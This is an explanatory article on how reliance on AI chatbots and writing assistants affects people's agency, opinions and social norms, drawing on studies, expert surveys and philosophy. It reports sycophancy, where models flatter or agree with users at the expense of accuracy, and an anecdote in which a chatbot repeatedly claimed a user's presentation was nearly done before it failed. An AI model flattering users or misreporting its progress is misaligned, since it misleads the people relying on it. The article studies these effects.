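# Dependence on AI for decisions, and its effects on individual agency, opinions and social norms

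## What AI advisers and writing assistants do, and what agency and social norms are

People increasingly ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems what to believe, what to do and how to word what they want to say. Reliance on AI means using a system's output as a basis for a belief, a decision or a message. Dependence is reliance so habitual that a person has difficulty deciding or functioning without the system. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists who study this reliance worry that someone who consults AI on every choice may end up with opinions and plans that are hardly their own. They also worry that, because a few companies' systems answer a very large public, a slant too slight to matter in one conversation could shift what a whole society treats as normal. Neither worry depends on the AI being wrong, since a person can lose control of a decision even when the advice is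 good.

### Chatbots, writing assistants and how people use them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People ask chatbots for advice about things like a rash, a rental contract or a quarrel with a sister. A writing assistant puts the same kind of model inside an email program or a word processor, where it finishes sentences, softens the tone of a paragraph or writes a full letter from a one-line instruction. People who open a chatbot usually know they have asked for advice, but a writing assistant often makes suggestions unasked, and any text they accept goes out under their own name.

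A model trained only on text is good at continuing a document but poor at answering questions, so developers train it further on human approval. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those picks, and the developer adjusts the chatbot over many rounds until its answers score well with the second model. This method makes chatbots clear, polite and useful. But people tend to approve of being agreed with, so it can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer echoing a user's mistake to a correct one, and that models trained on such raters' picks sometimes scored it higher too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model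 within days because the model had become sycophantic. The company traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Developers also train models on written rules and on tasks with checkable answers, so sycophancy varies a good deal from model to model.

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of evidence on advanced AI. The most detailed count of what people use these systems for covers only ChatGPT and ends in mid-2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort about a million conversations from consumer accounts. Users asked for information or advice in roughly 49% of messages and asked the system to produce something in 40%. The other 11% were mostly chat or self-expression.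 Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly four-fifths of conversations. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users wanted the system to edit, criticise or translate text they had already written.

People therefore use these systems mainly for advice and drafting. The counts don't measure how far people follow the advice, and they give a question about boiling eggs the same weight as one about divorce.

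### Agency

Agency is the capacity to form beliefs, make value judgements and act in ways that are one's own. All three parts turn up in an ordinary decision. Someone thinking of leaving a job has to form beliefs about their savings and their prospects elsewhere, decide how much security matters to them beside free time, and then either resign or stay. A chatbot can supply the forecast, the ranking of priorities and the resignation letter. (Developers also use the word "agent" for AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, which is a separate matter.)

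The phrase "one's own" in the definition is difficult because nobody forms beliefs alone. People take facts from newspapers, values from their parents and wording from greeting cards, and few would call a patient powerless because she follows her doctor's advice. Under one philosophical test, which John Christman developed in his work on autonomy, a value is a person's own if they would still accept it after reflecting on how they came to hold it. By that standard, advice from a machine is no worse in principle than advice from a friend. It can even add to agency. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that her landlord must return the deposit has a more accurate belief and a new course of action. Problems arise when a person's beliefs become inaccurate, their values are no longer authentically theirs, or their actions stop fitting their values, a condition that some researchers call situational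 disempowerment.

### Social norms

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out this definition in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She argues that people prefer to follow such a rule only if they hold two beliefs: an "empirical expectation" that enough other people follow it, and a "normative expectation" that enough other people think it ought to be followed and may disapprove of anyone who doesn't.

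Queueing at a bus stop meets both conditions. Most people wait their turn because others do and because they expect glares if they push in. If everyone else started pushing in, the patient ones would soon stop waiting. Brushing one's teeth is different, because a person would keep doing it whatever the neighbours did. Keeping to the right-hand side of the road also differs from queueing, because the fact that others keep right is reason enough to do it, even if nobody would disapprove of a person who didn't.

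Both conditions concern a person's beliefs about other people, which can be false. Prentice and Miller (1993) asked students at Princeton how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students typically rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which cannot be true of a whole student body. Many were privately uneasy and thought they were exceptions. A perceived norm is what a person believes others think or do, and it can govern behaviour even when hardly anyone privately agrees with it.

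The two expectations do not always influence behaviour equally. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009) had people divide a sum of money with a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done or thought one should do. When the two messages conflicted, choices followed what others had done. If that holds outside the laboratory, altering what people see of others' behaviour, including the emails, reviews and posts others appear to have written, could change a norm without first changing anyone's views about right and wrong.

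### Four routes of influence

An AI adviser affects a person most directly when its answer replaces their own judgement. For example, a man whose car needs an expensive repair might ask a chatbot whether to fix it or sell it, and then sell it because the chatbot recommended that. This may well be the right decision, but he hasn't weighed the options himself or considered how much he liked the car.

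An argument can also change a belief. Suppose a voter with no firm view on a plan to build flats near her home discusses it with a chatbot for ten minutes and comes away in favour. She has done some thinking, and whether her agency has suffered depends on whether the chatbot gave her relevant facts or exploited a weakness in her reasoning, which is roughly the difference between persuasion and manipulation.

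A drafted text can take the place of a person's own words. For example, a man who has to miss a friend's wedding might let an AI assistant write his apology. The draft is warmer than he would have written and mentions a regret he doesn't especially feel. When he sends it, his friend believes he feels that regret, though it began as a plausible sentence from the assistant. He may come to believe it too, because he signed the message.

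AI can affect social norms most widely when many people consult the same system. Suppose thousands of guests ask one chatbot how much money to give at a wedding, and it suggests much the same sum to each. Within a few seasons, people usually give that sum, couples expect it, and a guest who gives less feels stingy. Both of Bicchieri's expectations have changed, though no one intended this and no guest received bad or even unusual advice.

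### Who treats this as a risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes harm to human autonomy among the risks of AI. More than 100 independent experts guided its preparation, with nominations from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and classes harm to autonomy as systemic, along with labour-market disruption. It also raises concerns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and about the growing use of companion apps, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. The classification fits the wedding-gift example because the harm can build up while every system works as designed and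 nobody misuses it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks the danger against other AI risks. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of the 24 risks that was within their competence, members spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

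The panel rated loss of human agency and autonomy as a serious risk, but not among the five most severe, which had average scores of 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Its average estimate of the chance that loss of agency would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was between 5% and 10%, assuming governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The panel judged all 24 risks to be more severe without such precautions.

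These figures could be too high or too low. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, which suggests the estimates are too high. However, the scale was poorly suited to this risk. Its ten areas of harm included physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not a person's control over their own beliefs and choices, so experts had to rate a slow change in how people decide by effects such as deaths, financial losses or institutional collapse.

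Their written comments show how differently they interpreted the same item. One gave a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, reasoning that gradual disempowerment and the locking-in of present values could cause whole systems to fail. Another was thinking of suicides among people who use chatbots daily as therapists.

The glossary on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines loss of agency as delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, so that people may become disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled". It lists a closely related risk, overreliance, separately, defining it as trust in AI that leads to emotional or material dependence, which can also weaken autonomy. Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but 8th when every expert could name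 up to three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been more salient, or that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale did not capture.

Some of the experts also disagreed about who should deal with the problem. One held users primarily responsible because users do the delegating, and wanted better AI literacy and critical thinking when they delegate. Another raised the responsibility rating for developers to the maximum because their design choices determine how much autonomy a user keeps. On AI risks in general, the panel as a whole was closer to the second view. It judged users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose systems and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

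In a canvass with a looser format, Elon University (2026) collected some 300 pages of experts' essays and commentaries on human resilience in the age of AI. The contributors worried most about loss of agency, in matters from everyday choices to life-altering decisions. People who write essays on resilience have probably thought about agency more than most, which may explain part of the difference between the two exercises. Neither exercise measured an effect on anyone, which would require experiments.

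### How researchers measure an effect

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use the AI (the treatment group) or not (the control group). Random assignment tends to balance age, politics, education and everything else between the groups, so a clear difference between their averages at the end is probably caused by the AI. What that difference measures depends on what the control group does instead. If its members chat with the same AI about gardening, the difference measures the effect of the AI's argument, but if they read a leaflet making the same case, it measures only the chatbot's effect beyond that of the leaflet.

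Studies of opinion often ask people to rate a statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). If the control group averages 50 and the treatment group 55, the effect is 5 points, which researchers commonly report as 5 percentage points. They use the same term for shares of people. A rise from 40% to 44% of a group is an increase of 4 percentage points, or one-tenth in relative terms. An average effect of 5 points may mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

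To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58% of it. This change is modest for one person but could be important in a close election.

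Some participants in an experiment never use the tool they are offered. If 1,000 people get access to a writing assistant and only 400 ever open it, comparing those 400 with the control group would be misleading, because people who choose to use such a tool probably differ from people who ignore it. Researchers therefore often report the average effect on everyone assigned to get access. If that effect is 2 points, and access alone changed nothing for the 600 who never opened the tool, the average effect on the 400 users was 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points. The 2-point figure estimates the effect of offering the tool to a population like this one, and the 5-point figure estimates the effect on those who use it.

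Experiments of this kind are better suited to studying the first three routes than the fourth. Researchers can't compare a country that shares a chatbot with an identical country that doesn't have it, so the evidence on norms has to come from smaller comparisons, such as whether essays by people who use the same assistant are more alike than essays by people who write without one.

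## When relying on AI becomes a loss of agency

An experiment can show that people who use a chatbot decide differently from people who don't. It is harder to say whether they have lost anything, since the new decision may be better. Whether there is a loss depends on what they handed over to the chatbot and whether they could take it back.

### From reliance to dependence

Reliance is the broadest term, and relying on AI is usually harmless. A cook who asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken and follows the answer has relied on AI. Deference means giving the system's judgement more weight than one's own because one considers it the better judge. A man defers if he thinks the mole on his arm is nothing but books an appointment because a chatbot calls it suspicious. He still has an opinion but has decided to overrule it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a paper on how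 models respond when users disagree with them, reports that Kapania and colleagues (2022) found that some users in India defer whatever the stakes.

The usual example of cognitive offloading is the calculator. A shopper who adds up a bill with one still decides for herself whether she can afford the coat. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with cognitive surrender, a pattern they also found in experiments, in which people adopt the system's answer without constructing their own. If the shopper asks a chatbot which of two mortgages to take and signs for the one it names without comparing them, she has surrendered the decision, because she never formed a view of her own.

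A loss of skill shows when people work without the tool. Shaw and Nave cite work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that suggests endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, can get worse at unaided diagnosis after repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained. Earlier tools such as calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved time without that decline in knowledge, perhaps because they left the reasoning to the student.

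Dependence concerns how well a person copes without the system. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) grades it from none to severe. At the mild level, people check the chatbot habitually or feel uneasy without it, and at the moderate level they have difficulty functioning without it. The paper's sample remark for the severe level is "I can't get through my day without you". Dependence and loss of skill can occur separately. A retired endoscopist may have lost the skill of performing endoscopies and not miss it. Someone who never learned to write a formal letter can depend on a chatbot to write one without having lost any skill.

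### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, when they wrote the paper, and they wanted a definition they could apply to chat transcripts. (Their team went on to analyse 1.5 million conversations, of which fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for disempowerment.) They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

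- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are inauthentic, meaning untrue to their own values;
- their actions don't fit their values.

A conversation with an AI system is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations, and they think each person has to discover these for themselves.

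Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. She may then choose wrongly even if she follows her own values. Alternatively, she knows the forest matters ecologically, but during the conversation she gives in, without noticing, to pressure to put economic needs first, so the value judgement isn't hers. In a third case, she knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but is short of time and asks the AI to draft her public comment. If she submits a draft that misstates her position, her beliefs and values are intact but her action doesn't reflect them. A chatbot that talked a sincere supporter of development into defending the forest would disempower her just as much.

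Deferring to a doctor does not necessarily disempower a patient by this definition. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient understands about her own health, which creates what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what she considers her best interests. Medical institutions train doctors in ethics and treat patient autonomy as a central principle because they recognise this danger. A patient is not disempowered in any of the three ways if she understands her condition, wants above all to keep walking, and accepts the operation her surgeon recommends for that purpose.

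Losing a skill does not always disempower someone either. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still find out where she is and go where she wants. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if it was integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what one values or acting on those values. Khamassi and colleagues instead use GPS as a warning, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Turn-by-turn directions take over part of the work of finding one's way, and regular use of language models may likewise leave people with less practice in reasoning and putting things into words. The two arguments are compatible, because most people can manage without navigating by the stars, but someone out of practice at reasoning will struggle to notice that a belief is false or that a draft misstates her view.

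The definition of situational disempowerment has a gap, because it concerns outcomes rather than capacities. A man who takes every belief from an accurate chatbot, and lets it choose actions that happen to suit his values, would hardly count as situationally disempowered. But he would be helpless if the chatbot went wrong. Since agency is a capacity, he has lost much of it.

### The argument from dependence

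The general argument that dependence erodes agency has appeared in pieces across several recent papers. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A person has agency to the extent that their beliefs, values and actions are their own.
2. These become a person's own when the person weighs reasons, notices what matters and decides. Habitual delegation to AI replaces that process.
3. An AI adviser differs from a human expert because it covers far more of life, gives similar answers to very many people and isn't accountable for them.
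4. Widespread dependence on AI therefore reduces agency, even if ordinary reliance on experts doesn't.

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe how people could delegate the forming of their beliefs to AI. A person adopts a belief because of how a chatbot framed or recommended it, then keeps reasoning and acting on it long after the conversation. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there. In time other people see her as part of a "posh" set, and she comes to see herself that way too, though her own beliefs might have led her to the cheaper Aldi. If she had asked for a shop with good prices and good quality, she would have supplied the standards herself, and the researchers would call this only cognitive offloading.

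A neighbour's casual tip could have had the same effect. Guingrich and colleagues answer that a neighbour passes on a belief somebody already holds, while a chatbot generates one the user wouldn't have reached alone. It is unclear why that difference should matter to the shopper. Their more important point is that a person can be dependent and still feel that she made up her own mind, because dependence lies in what caused the belief.

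The problem is sharper when AI acts for people, because an assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and location can act without the person ever making a decision. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) describe such systems as intercepting a person's initiatives, for instance by proposing a reply or a restaurant before the person has thought of one. Designers want assistants to avoid surprising their users, so a user may have little reason to ask whether she wanted what the assistant proposed or did.

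### Delegation by choice

A nurse with two children might let a chatbot plan her family's meals, budget and holidays because she would rather give her attention to her patients and the children. She depends on it so much that her household would be in disarray for weeks without it. Yet on some well-known philosophical accounts of autonomy, or self-government, she has exercised her autonomy by delegating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic.

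Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish he didn't, and if he lights up, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but others took up his idea as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin added that people must come to identify with a desire in the right way, for example without being manipulated or deceived. He called this condition procedural independence. As Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical*, this approach counts any values as consistent with autonomy if a person accepts them on their own. The nurse has thought about her wish to delegate and approves of it, and nobody tricked her into it.

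Her case shows that the premise about habitual delegation is too strong as stated, because a person can make an arrangement her own without weighing every choice that follows from it. But her approval could itself have grown out of months of friendly offers from the chatbot to take on one more task. Asking whether she approves of her own approval only raises the same question about that second approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered this kind of regress by appealing to a person's satisfaction with their motives, an absence of "restlessness or resistance". But someone who depends on AI and is perfectly content would easily meet that condition.

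Dworkin's later view suits the problem better. In 1988 he dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires, and defined autonomy partly as the capacity to ask whether they do. The nurse keeps this capacity as long as she can look at the month's plan and wonder whether her family wants to live like this. She would lose it if she took that question to the chatbot too and accepted whatever it replied.

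Relational theorists, many of them feminist philosophers, object that such accounts assume a self-sufficient chooser. Baumann (2008) argues that people are neither self-made nor self-sufficient, and that they shouldn't aim to be. On this view the nurse's dependence is not in itself a defect, since everybody's autonomy rests on other people. Relational theorists ask instead whether a relationship helps her work out what she wants. Schiller and colleagues note that an AI assistant is an odd partner for this because it exists as an assistant only in relation to its user, whereas a human assistant has a standpoint and a life apart from the employer. The AI system may therefore offer less of the friction through which friends and colleagues help people find out what they think.

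People can also be content to depend on AI because the dependence has changed what they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. A man who has let a chatbot write every difficult message for two years may say he never cared about finding his own words. That may be true, or he may have stopped caring once it became hard. This second explanation is easy to overuse, because people often give up activities for good reasons, as many did when they replaced horses with cars. Seeing what the man prefers after a few weeks of writing for himself would help show which explanation is right, since writing his own messages would again be a realistic option.

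### The chatbot as part of the mind

If a tool can be part of a person's mind, using it doesn't replace their thinking. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagined two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the notebook entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers.

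In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make it convincing to count Otto's notebook as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They regard the first three as crucial and the fourth as debatable. They thought the Internet would probably not meet these conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Some people who use chatbots today fit that description.

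*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) replies that language models make too many mistakes to deserve automatic endorsement, so a person who uses one well consults it rather than extending their mind with it. This is a persuasive description of good practice, but people who surrender to a chatbot's answers do endorse them automatically. For them, the more important condition is that the person endorsed the information in the past, as Otto did when he chose what to write in his notebook. A chatbot composes new claims that its user has never considered. There are many degrees of integration between these extremes, and *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) says the degree can depend on factors such as trust, ease of access and personalisation.

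Even if a chatbot becomes part of someone's mind, their agency is still at risk. A developer can change a chatbot overnight for everyone who uses it, whereas only Otto edits his notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. On their theory, an update that changed a chatbot's advice could amount to altering its users' minds without asking them.

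### Deferring to a better judge

Most people would be worse off if they stopped deferring to experts. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a person on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the adviser will be right on about 27 of those. If the person always follows the adviser, she gets 90 right, but if she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, she gets only about 80. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski used reasoning of this kind to argue that a reliable authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them.

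Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the familiar objections to total deference to experts become stronger when the expert is an AI system that outperforms humans. People impressed by the system's record may assume its output already reflects whatever they know. The system gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that warn people when a human expert has reached the limits of their knowledge. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no reasoning to fall back on. This last objection applies more to a scan-reading program than to a chatbot, which will give reasons for almost anything, though they may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

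Lange proposes instead that people treat the AI's output as strong evidence to weigh alongside their own. On this view, they should defer to the AI unless the question lies outside the field in which it has proved reliable, it has shown bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reason to think it missed something. In the example above, if the person could identify four of the seven questions that she got right and the adviser got wrong, and deferred on all the others, she would get 94 right.

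This defence of deference covers fewer decisions than it seems to, because it depends on evidence that the adviser is reliable. Nobody has measured the accuracy of advice on whether to leave a marriage, and when the question is what someone should care about, there may be no independent answer to check the advice against. Chatbots answer questions about marriages as readily as questions about rashes, so people can use them for many decisions on which nobody has shown them to be reliable.

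Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, contrast language models with human advisers on accountability. People who rely on a doctor or a lawyer hand over only part of a decision and can challenge the advice, and the adviser is bound by professional rules. Reliance on a language model, they warn, may become total, with hidden reasoning and no liability or recourse. This warning is too strong for many everyday uses, because users can ask a chatbot for alternatives and argue with its answers. The comparison also makes human advice look like a better option than it is for the many people who can't afford it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that AI can widen access to expertise and improve poor decisions.

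When millions of people get similar advice, second opinions become a weaker safeguard, even though the similarity doesn't by itself reduce anyone's agency. A woman unsure about her doctor's opinion can ask another doctor or a friend. But if her doctor and her friend have both relied on the same chatbot, the friend will repeat the doctor's opinion, and she won't get Lange's warning sign, an authority who disagrees. One of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues imagined a world in which people delegate decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, losing their ability to think critically while those companies gain influence.

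The argument that dependence on AI reduces agency is strongest when people delegate value judgements to it, can't easily stop doing so, and have few independent sources to check its answers against. The argument doesn't show that a typical user ends up with less agency overall, because the same system may also let people do things they couldn't do before.

### People who feel more capable with AI

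Many regular users believe that relying on AI increases their agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an ethnographic study that followed 51 people (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin) between April and July 2025. The main participants all used a chatbot daily, and some brought a friend or relative. They recorded short videos about their AI use and then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. The researchers interviewed 12 of them again later. Google funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

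A stronger sense of agency was the experience participants reported most often. Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and they sorted the gains into five kinds:

| Kind of agency | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Getting tasks done | Liam photographed a broken door, and ChatGPT helped him fix it |
| Cognitive | Thinking clearly and forming opinions | Lazar discussed philosophy with AI to structure his thoughts |
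| Affective | Understanding and managing emotions | Angela used AI to reach clarity when she was angry |
| Relational | Dealing with other people | Teddy compared personality profiles to prepare for an interview |
| Structural | Handling institutions | Koh learned enough about autism services to judge his son's clinicians |

Structural gains were the rarest. Participants felt more capable in their own lives but generally no more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself.

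Some people still felt they had gained from using AI after it seriously failed them. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to make an investor presentation, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult and had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. Others felt no gain, including Isaac, a young man in Singapore who had long felt in control of his life and used AI often, but only to look things up.

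Many participants also worried about what they might be losing. Travis, who was greatly relieved to have AI's help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Lila, who already doubted herself, kept revising emails with ChatGPT and became more convinced that its writing was better than hers.

How far these feelings count as evidence depends on what they are about. Liam is in a good position to know that his door works. People can also report with some authority that they feel relieved, or feel that they know their own minds better. If Frankfurt was right that being satisfied with one's motives helps to make them one's own, such feelings may even be part of agency. Claims about causes are weaker evidence. Angela credited AI with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired, but nobody knows what she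 would have done without it. The study had no comparison group, and its focus on daily users probably left out people who had tried a chatbot, found it useless and given up.

Feelings are least reliable as evidence about a person's own judgement and skills. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that workers may not realise they are offloading their thinking, and that in several studies people adopted AI output with little scrutiny while growing more confident in themselves. Such a person would feel the same gain that Rhonda describes. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be gains in confidence without any new skill. Travis's fear is no more conclusive, since hesitating over one sum doesn't show that he has lost the ability to add.

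Some of the encouragement may also rest on a mistake about what a chatbot is. Sheilagh, a musician, said it felt as if the AI were invested in her growth. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the philosopher Marchegiani's argument that false beliefs about a chatbot's human qualities weaken the connection between what people intend and what they do. Sheilagh may have been speaking loosely, but the mistake would matter if she gave up a steady job because she thought the chatbot believed in her.

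Charmaine, an office worker in Singapore, offers slightly better evidence than most. She uses AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings, earns more than she used to, and says her colleagues have told her she speaks differently and thinks more broadly. A stronger test would be a meeting she couldn't use AI to prepare for.

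## What an available AI answer does to people's judgement

Someone who uses a chatbot every day can't easily tell how they would have decided without it, but experiments can estimate this. In two recent sets of experiments, researchers made the chatbot give wrong answers to see how often people would reject them.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave looked for cognitive surrender in three experiments, in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at short puzzles. They adapted the puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

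The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. A third worked alone. The others had a ChatGPT window beside each of seven puzzles, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random and always with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong.

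People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31% is a fairer measure, though it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. If the chatbot's availability didn't affect accuracy on those puzzles, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people did consult it.

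Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those with unlimited time. Even with the time limit, people with a correct chatbot did much better than people who had unlimited time but no chatbot.

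In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, about twice as often as the control group. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. The treatment also raised people's accuracy without the chatbot, from 42% to 64%. So although this group rejected wrong advice more often, the advice still left them 19 points below their accuracy without the chatbot, compared with 12 points for the control group.

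In the three experiments combined, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored well on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to accept them. Intelligence seems to have mattered mainly after the chatbot had answered, since people who rarely opened the chat were no more intelligent than frequent users. They did, however, trust AI less and enjoy effortful thinking more.

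Overall, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, but some of these people may have worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves. Their answers alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

### How accurate the AI has to be

These figures make it possible to work out when access to a chatbot is an advantage. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles. In the first experiment, the expected accuracy of people with access, in per cent, is

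71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*).

People working alone were right 45.8% of the time. Average accuracy with access to the chatbot equals that when the chatbot is right about 36% of the time, so access helps on average if the chatbot is right more often than that. In the experiment, the chatbot was right only about half the time, and access still raised people's average accuracy to roughly 51%.

With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the formula gives 67%, which is far better than 46%, but people who copied every answer would have got 90%. Their main mistake would be to consult the chatbot too little. The formula assumes that people would use a good chatbot as they used this one, but they would probably open it more often once they knew how accurate it was.

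The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone, as the third experiment illustrates. Its figures for accuracy without AI are less precise than the first experiment's, because each person tried only one puzzle without the chatbot.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | With correct AI | With wrong AI | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
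| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

A chatbot that is right 45% of the time would help the first two groups and harm the third.

In the first experiment, a rise of 10 points in the chatbot's accuracy would raise people's accuracy by about 4 points. In the second experiment, the same rise would add about 6 points for frequent users with unlimited time. The more people consult a system, the more their accuracy depends on the system's. If a new version of the chatbot were worse at some type of question, its users would become worse at it too, even if they thought as carefully as before.

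Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People in the first experiment did this poorly, following right answers only 13 points more often than wrong ones. With reward and feedback, the difference grew to about 34 points. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research which found that people also make less use of good advice than they could when combining it with their own judgement.

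Mistakes in the puzzles were relatively easy to catch, because anyone could check the answer by adding the price of the bat to the price of the ball. Many questions that people ask chatbots cannot be checked this way.

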